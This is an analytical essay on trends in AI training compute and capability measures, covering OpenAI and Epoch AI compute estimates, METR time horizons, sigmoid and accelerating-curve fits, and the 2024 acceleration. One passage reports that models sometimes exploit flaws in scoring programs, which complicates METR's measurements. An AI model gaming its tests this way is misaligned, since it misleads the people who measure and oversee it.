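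The slope of the trend changed around 2010, when deep learning began to spread. The change in late 2015 is closer to a level shift. Large companies began to train models such as AlphaGo with budgets far above everyone else's, and these models started a separate trend 100 to 1,000 times higher. Regular models continued at their old pace.

This could explain OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months. A single trend line that starts among regular models and ends among large ones includes the gap between the two groups as well as the growth within each. Over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute that doubled every 5.7 months would have grown by a factor of about 1,600. To grow by a factor of 300,000, it would also have had to jump by a factor of 190, which is within the range that Sevilla and colleagues report. If so, the forecast failed because it treated a one-off jump as part of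 the yearly growth.

The evidence for two separate trends is not strong. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by intuition and later justified the choice with a statistical threshold. They say they are not confident in the distinction, and that the slower growth of the large models may be noise. When they looked only at record-setting models, they found equally fast growth before and after September 2015.

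### Why the growth could not last

A training run can use more compute in three ways: more chips, faster chips or more time. Early growth came mostly from more chips, according to OpenAI's published calculations. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days. In 2016, Google's Neural Architecture Search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. That is 400 times as many chips, each less than three times as fast, running for five times as long. Together, these increases multiplied compute by about 5,400.

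Much of this growth was researchers catching up to the hardware that a large company could already afford. In 2012 they used far less, partly because they had few ways to spread training over many chips. Once they had the software and the budgets, they could go from two GPUs to 800 within a few years, but another 400-fold increase would take 320,000 GPUs.

Cost was the most obvious limit. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. Starting from $5 million, growth by a factor of 570,000 would bring the price to $2.8 trillion. Even if chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years, the hardware for one run in 2023 would cost about $440 billion. OpenAI put the whole world's spending on computer hardware at around $1 trillion a year. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) warned that experiments would quickly become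 unaffordable if they kept growing so fast.

Larger orders also take longer to fill. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no delay for renting less than $30 million worth of GPUs and about half a year for buying up to $1 billion worth. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. A company that doubled its compute every 3.4 months would have to order hardware several doublings ahead, before it knew whether the previous run had been worth the money.

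Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. But lengthening a run from one week to three months multiplies its compute by only 13, and a second increase of that size would make each run last more than three years. Epoch AI therefore expects that compute may grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

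Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months for long. They projected training costs by extending OpenAI's trend, and named hardware availability and engineering difficulties as further obstacles. They also noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that popularised deep learning in 2012. Doubling every 3.4 months until GPT-3 would have meant a much larger increase, by a factor of about 140 million.

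They were right that the old rate would not last, but less accurate about what would follow. CSET's summary of the report says that further progress would require shifting partly from ever more compute to more efficient algorithms and specialised applications. Instead, compute kept growing exponentially, at a lower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's old rate was about 11.5 times a year.

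The present rate may also be partly temporary. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Leading developers can expand faster than that supply by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and a share of 25% can at most quadruple. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that their growth would then depend much more directly on total chip production.

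### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Training compute for OpenAI's numbered models grew even faster than the industry's, with each full generation using roughly 100 times as much as the one before. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | |
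| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 106 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 163 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. If so, the growth in training compute across GPT generations reversed. A series that tracks only record-setting training runs cannot show this reversal. xAI's Grok 4 had set the latest record in July, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

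Epoch AI's explanation involves two stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and post-training, in which developers refine its behaviour. Most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls these numbers rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

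Applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 would have produced a still better model, but Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale would have required many experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model, and training data that OpenAI did not yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. These accounts of OpenAI's reasons are inferences by outsiders.

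Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary because post-training had grown from a small base. By one estimate, it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example becomes $200 million in eight months, as much as the original pre-training. Any further increase then raises the total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

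It is hard to tell whether this has happened. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but late that month Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Growth of 5 times a year would have raised the record to about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations by then. Either growth has slowed again or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to follow it. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and the top of its range is four times the bottom. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, about six times as many as GPT-4.5. If that is roughly right, the rise has resumed, but one forum estimate is weak evidence.

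### What training compute still indicates

After GPT-4, the models trained with the most compute were often not the best ones. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than 3 times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies. A forecaster who inferred capability from the compute of the best models would have expected little progress, and one who ranked models by compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

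The final training run also accounts for a shrinking share of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run took less. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total. METR has since found that growth in compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration either. More compute still tends to produce a better model when the training method stays the same, but when the method changes, as it did with reasoning models, the model trained with more compute may not be the better one.

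## METR's time horizon: one series, several growth rates

Training compute no longer ranks models reliably, so many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon, a measure of what models can do. It has risen from seconds to many hours, but its estimated growth rate depends on which years we include. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time is 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 17 in one year.

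### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's 228 tasks are mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four engineers usually attempt each task while being timed, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for 1 hour and 4 hours, this is 2 hours). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid times, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, without help, and the time they take doesn't count.

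For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At *p* = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter.

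On an older version of the suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply a β of 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so a chart of 80% horizons would have shown no progress.

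That difference may be noise in β. METR has also tried a formula in which all models share one β. Nguyen and Fithian found that on 11 of 12 measures, this formula predicted results on unseen tasks better than one with a separate β for each model. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time.

The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. Running a model on the same task again adds little information, because the model tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

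In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other agents and few penalize mistakes. These are serious problems for reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of ordinary work, but they matter less for the doubling time. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long and the doubling time would stay the same. A bias would change the doubling time only if it grew or shrank with task length.

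### The values, and why the window matters

The values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last column is calculated from the values and release dates.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.2 |
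| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

Growth was slowest between GPT-4 and o1, and METR's doubling times suggest that 2023 was the slow year. Doubling every 89 days for two years gives 8.2 doublings, and doubling every 131 days for three years gives 8.4, so adding 2023 to the window adds a year but almost no growth. This calculation is rough because METR fits its trend to all the models in a window, not just to its first and last days. Still, it explains why moving the start of the window by one year changes the doubling time so much.

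The longest window also combines two versions of the suite. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed large changes to the software through which models use tools. A trend that starts in 2019 must therefore take its first values from the older suite.

In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). GPT-5's horizon, for example, was 214 minutes in January and about 3 hours in Lee's list from April. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or 29 days of growth at the fastest of the three rates. Spread over two years of data, it would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 by only a few days, so the correction changed the level of recent values much more than the trend.

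### One exponential, a break or constant acceleration

METR's original analysis fitted a single exponential with a doubling time of about seven months and an R² of 0.98. As the eight-point example showed, a line can have an R² that high even when the slope has doubled. The later data fit a single exponential badly. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every 3.4 months. If this fast growth were only a rebound from the slow period in 2023, it would have faded by then. Epoch AI tested four measures and also found that this series had accelerated.

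Reasoning models, the usual explanation for a break in 2024, can explain why growth remained fast, but they can't explain a break early in the year unless developers were already using similar training methods. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which closely resemble METR's tasks. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set records in May and June.

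The tasks could also explain part of the break. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but requires a much larger gain.

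This could produce a false acceleration as models pass through the flat range, but METR's chart seems unaffected because its straight-line formula does not account for that range. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, their plot was almost identical to METR's chart. The growth in the chart therefore reflects growth in ability on these tasks, even though the minutes are unreliable for models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes.

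A third possibility is that growth keeps accelerating, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. One such curve is the hyperbola, *y* = *A*/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. METR tested it in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. Since GPT-4, the doubling times in the table have fallen from 6.2 months to 3.7 and then 3.0, as they would if growth kept accelerating. But the last value is very uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about 8 months, which would mean growth had become slower than the original trend. At 66 hours, it would be about 6 weeks, which would be a sharp acceleration.

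### The sigmoid hypothesis

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a plateau is about as well supported as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection point, after which the curve begins to level off, was 6 June 2025.

The early part of a sigmoid is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. If *y* is the time horizon and *K* its ceiling, a sigmoid follows

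d*y*/d*t* = *r* · *y* · (1 − *y*/*K*)

Its proportional growth rate is therefore *r*(1 − *y*/*K*). This is 0.999*r* at a thousandth of the ceiling and still 0.9*r* at a tenth. The series doubles 6.6 times between those points while its growth rate falls by only a tenth, a change that noise can easily hide. The rate then falls quickly, to 0.5*r* at the inflection, where the series reaches half the ceiling. Getting there from a tenth of the ceiling takes about 3.2 of the original doubling times, or just over a year if the doubling time is four months. A good exponential fit therefore does little to rule out an inflection only a year away.

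The same mathematics makes a ceiling hard to estimate in advance, so the sigmoid's better fit needs scrutiny. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. However, Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while estimating GPT-4's horizon at 8 minutes instead of 4 adds only 16, so the few longest horizons largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

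Results from 2026 allow a better test of the sigmoid fit, which has its inflection in June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection. METR's January 2026 table gives time horizons of 121 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the curve passes between these values in June, it levels off somewhere between 4 and 7 hours. The fit's own plateau was probably lower, because it used METR's older task suite, which gave these models shorter horizons.

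The simple sigmoid failed within months. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the newest model in the fit and reached 4 hours and 49 minutes on the older suite. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, though its confidence interval extends down to 5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, more than twice the highest plausible ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two components:

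*h* = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and the base and reasoning components each follow a separate sigmoid over time. The reasoning component is zero for systems without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so the results from the spring aren't evidence against it.

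The paper supports the idea with a theorem about products of sigmoids, but the theorem doesn't explain the 2024 acceleration. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and every sigmoid's growth rate falls over time, so a product of sigmoids can only bend downwards on a log scale. The fitted model can bend upwards because reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂ · reasoning, which contributes little growth at first and more later.

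Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth will continue only if a new breakthrough arrives when reasoning levels off. METR's data can't show whether that will happen. Past records also can't rule out a ceiling, because someone can always fit a new sigmoid with a higher ceiling.

### At the edge of the task suite

METR can estimate a 50% horizon well only if its suite contains many tasks that the model solves and many that it doesn't. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. The current suite includes tasks of up to about 30 hours, but few are that long. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of that range in May 2026, METR reported "at least 16 hours" instead of a precise value. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR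 warned that measurements at that level are noisy.

An invented example shows how sensitive the result becomes. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and the model's odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. If the model solves five of the ten, its horizon is 16 hours. If it solves six, its horizon is 32 hours, and if it solves seven, 68 hours. METR's real fit is steadier because it also uses shorter tasks, but when a model solves nearly all of those, they provide little information about where its success rate will fall to 50%.

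Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the suite is exhausted only at a success rate of 50%, which he considers a low bar. It can still measure improvement at 80% or 95%. This is a good reason to follow the 80% series for longer, though models would eventually exhaust the suite at that level too. The 80% series also measures a different aspect of progress if β changes from model to model.

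Cheating adds another uncertainty. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count that run. Its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave three time horizons, depending on how METR scored cheating, and METR considered none of them robust. Suppose a model honestly succeeds in four of ten runs, cheats in two and fails in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 50% if METR discards those runs. If cheating changed the odds this much at every task length, then with the β of Claude Opus 4.5 the longest horizon would be four times the shortest. That gap is two doublings, or about six months of progress at the fast rate since 2024.

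A flattening at the upper end of the task suite may mean only that the suite lacks harder tasks, and a jump may mean that a model solved one or two more hard tasks. Adding new tasks won't necessarily fix this. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight-line relation between human time and difficulty should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 30 hours and tasks that take 100, a small improvement will produce a large jump in the time horizon. If it rises steeply, the horizon will seem to stall while ability keeps growing. The series can also have gaps, because METR may skip some model releases (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

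### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper also claims that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The article also reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

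The continued growth is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026, when the two-component model levels off. But METR changed the tasks at the same time, so this is not a clean test.

METR included tests of judgment that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

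A test on which every model scores zero is too hard to show progress, whereas an exhausted suite is too easy. Models could get much closer to designing a useful evaluation while still scoring zero, and the first useful design would then look like a sudden jump. The philosophy test avoids this because it can measure improvement below the human level.

In July, METR had already proposed a measure without a pass mark, the *expenditure horizon*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget that buys the same improvement from an AI agent as from human researchers. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

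METR estimated the human cost of a 1% speedup at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. Six AI models tried to improve an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The newer models did better, but a series that starts at zero has no doubling time, so these results can't yet confirm or contradict the trend in the time horizon.

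### Real research tasks inside AI companies

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that METR's trend is badly misleading about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. The METR time horizons he derives from ECI scores are 33 times as long as his OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as his Google estimate. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

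Naam gives one reason to expect a gap in level. METR times people with general skills, while an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. But the longer horizons in his comparison were converted from another index rather than measured. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure. That comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos Preview.

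A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, so the claim about slower growth matters more here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the data. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

We can draw a rough logistic curve through these two groups, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, and at that rate it would double in about a year and a half. The 80% values are much less certain because they are far outside the range of the two groups. But the calculation suggests that Naam's finding of slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. At 50%, the doubling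 time on OpenAI's real tasks is within the range of METR's doubling times, though longer than in METR's trend since 2024.

OpenAI warns that staff may also have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates understate the models' improvement if staff began to hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if staff learned to pick tasks that suit agents. The mix matters because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. To separate the models' improvement from changes in the mix, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same set of real tasks.

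## The acceleration of 2024 on four capability measures

METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024, but that series alone cannot show whether AI models improved faster in general or only on METR's tasks. Epoch AI looked for a similar acceleration beyond those tasks in two analyses. One fitted a trend line with a change in slope to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) alone, and the other, from April 2026, compared eight curves on four measures and found an acceleration on three of the measures.

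### A bend in the ECI

For the ECI analysis, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point, and chose the one with the smallest residual sum of squares, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time fell from about seven months to four.

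The evidence for this bend is moderate. A single line already has an R² of about 0.94, and adding the bend raises it to 0.965. The BIC is also better with the bend, at 47.0 versus 50.4 without it. But when Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 records, the single line had the better BIC in about a fifth of them. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the pace of progress may have risen by anywhere from about a third to about threefold. The interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024. For METR's time horizon, the same method gives a smaller acceleration of 40%, dated to October 2024.

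Epoch AI compared its two-line fit only with a single straight line. Two lines also fit better than one when a trend steepens gradually, so the result supports an acceleration but does not show that it began on a particular date.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 report included curves that steepen smoothly. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. The mathematics index combines answers to individual questions from several tests, including FrontierMath, using the same kind of statistical model as the ECI. On WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI corrected the scores for guessing. For example, if guessing gives 50% and the highest achievable accuracy is 90%, an accuracy of 70%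 counts as halfway.

Epoch AI selected the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release;
- the main numbered models from three companies;
- the best score available on each day;
- daily values on straight lines drawn between successive records.

The last of these concerns a side effect of release schedules. If the best score stays flat until the next release, a chart with one release a year is almost a year out of date just before each new model. Switching to monthly releases would remove most of that delay, so progress would seem to speed up even if the underlying technology improved at a constant rate.

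The table lists the eight curves, where *y* is the score and *t* is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with an estimated break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Keeps rising, by less each year |
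| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Keeps rising, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Since the time horizon enters as a logarithm, a straight line there already means exponential growth.

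Epoch AI ranked the curves by their six-month forecast errors in cross-validation. It then repeated the ranking, leaving out one data point or a tenth of the days each time, to see whether the order changed. A curve that beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. The single line did best on WeirdML. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of selecting the data.

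The reasoning split had an advantage, however, because it started with a label for each model, while any change in the other curves had to be inferred from the scores. Epoch AI chose those labels after reasoning models had become important. The result is good evidence that the labels describe the data well, but a forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have known to use them.

### A one-off break or continuing acceleration

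On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves forecast about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Six-month forecasts cannot easily separate them, as an invented example shows. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year for two years and then 15 points a year for two more. The quadratic *y* = 4.5*t* + 1.75*t*² matches the index at the start, after two years and after four, and in between it is never more than 1.75 points away, which is often less than the error in a single model's ECI score.

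| Time after the last measurement | Two lines | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| 2 years | 76 | 90 |
| 4 years | 106 | 148 |

After six months the forecasts differ by about 2 points, which noise could hide. After two years they differ by 14 points, which is a sevenfold difference in time horizon if the horizon doubles every 5 points. A forecaster who needs to know when AI will reach some dangerous ability therefore has to choose between curves that past data barely distinguish. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single break is a simple scenario and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

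Knowing what caused the acceleration would help predict future progress. Progress could settle at a new constant pace if developers made a one-time switch to a better training method, but the pace could keep rising if AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

The timing fits this explanation poorly. OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the ECI break. The time horizon has the same problem, since its faster trend began around February or March 2024, according to the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*.

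A jump in September 2024 could explain part of the mismatch. Epoch AI's ECI analysis required its two lines to meet, which can make a jump appear as a bend several months earlier. In a later analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found slopes of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024.

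But the non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore understates their pace from early 2024, which was not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. On the older version of METR's suite, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, had a time horizon of 30 minutes, against 22 minutes for o1-preview. The confidence intervals overlap, but there is no sign in these results that fast progress in 2024 required reasoning output.

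Progress in 2023 may look slow partly because a frontier series tracks only record scores. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 seven and a half months later, but the series shows none of this gain until Anthropic overtakes GPT-4. Both scores are uncertain by several points. Still, while competitors catch up with a leader, the series looks flat, and progress seems to speed up once they pass it.

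The clearest evidence for a jump comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained the reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its non-reasoning V3. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. The 6.6-point gain equals almost half a year of progress at the new pace. On METR's older suite, the time horizon rose from 18 to 27 minutes, a little over half a doubling. The comparison supports a one-off gain from reasoning training, but it does little to explain why later models kept improving quickly.

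Even this comparison changes several things at once. R1 received more reinforcement learning, wrote out its reasoning, and used more *inference compute*, the computing power spent on producing an answer. Epoch AI notes that all three changes spread within the same few months, so its split between reasoning models and others is imperfect. In the later analysis, it counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. All new models from March 2025 onwards therefore fall in the reasoning group, and the two groups overlap for less than six months. Separating the causes would require models that differ in only one of them, such as two versions with the same training but different limits on how much they can write.

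The causes of the acceleration matter for forecasts because they may end at different times. Compute for reinforcement learning, for example, can grow faster than total training compute only until it makes up a large share of the total. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, includes a scenario in which the time horizon returns to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026.

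### What WeirdML adds

Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and AI companies have deliberately tried to improve performance. Progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

WeirdML complicates this account because it also consists of automatically scored programming tasks, so easy checking alone was evidently not enough to produce a measurable acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has focused little on working under WeirdML's restrictions of five attempts and no tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. Epoch AI's forecasting test on WeirdML began in January 2025, after the first reasoning models were released, so it could not measure how far off the old trend's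 predictions for those models would have been.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts WeirdML scores into time horizons, using estimated rather than measured human working times. It finds a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026, and a single curve fits well. Individual results still suggest a jump with o1-preview. The time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, doubling about every five months. Less than three months later, o1-preview reached 6.2 hours, and its confidence interval does not overlap with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The time horizon then doubled about every six and a half months, reaching 38 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. On these few models, reasoning brought a one-time gain but no faster growth afterwards.

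WeirdML is also poorly suited to detecting small changes in pace. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a model rising from 140 to 150 ECI points gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML but 47 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles of the same estimated difficulty. If scores on both tests were equally noisy, the same acceleration would be much harder to see on WeirdML. Its straight line is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, though it shows that the faster pace need not appear on every programming test.

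### Could the measures share an error?

An acceleration on three measures is less convincing if the measures are not independent. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME among the 59 benchmarks that the ECI now covers, and all three are also in the mathematics index. The ECI also includes WeirdML. METR's time horizon is more independent because it uses METR's own task suite.

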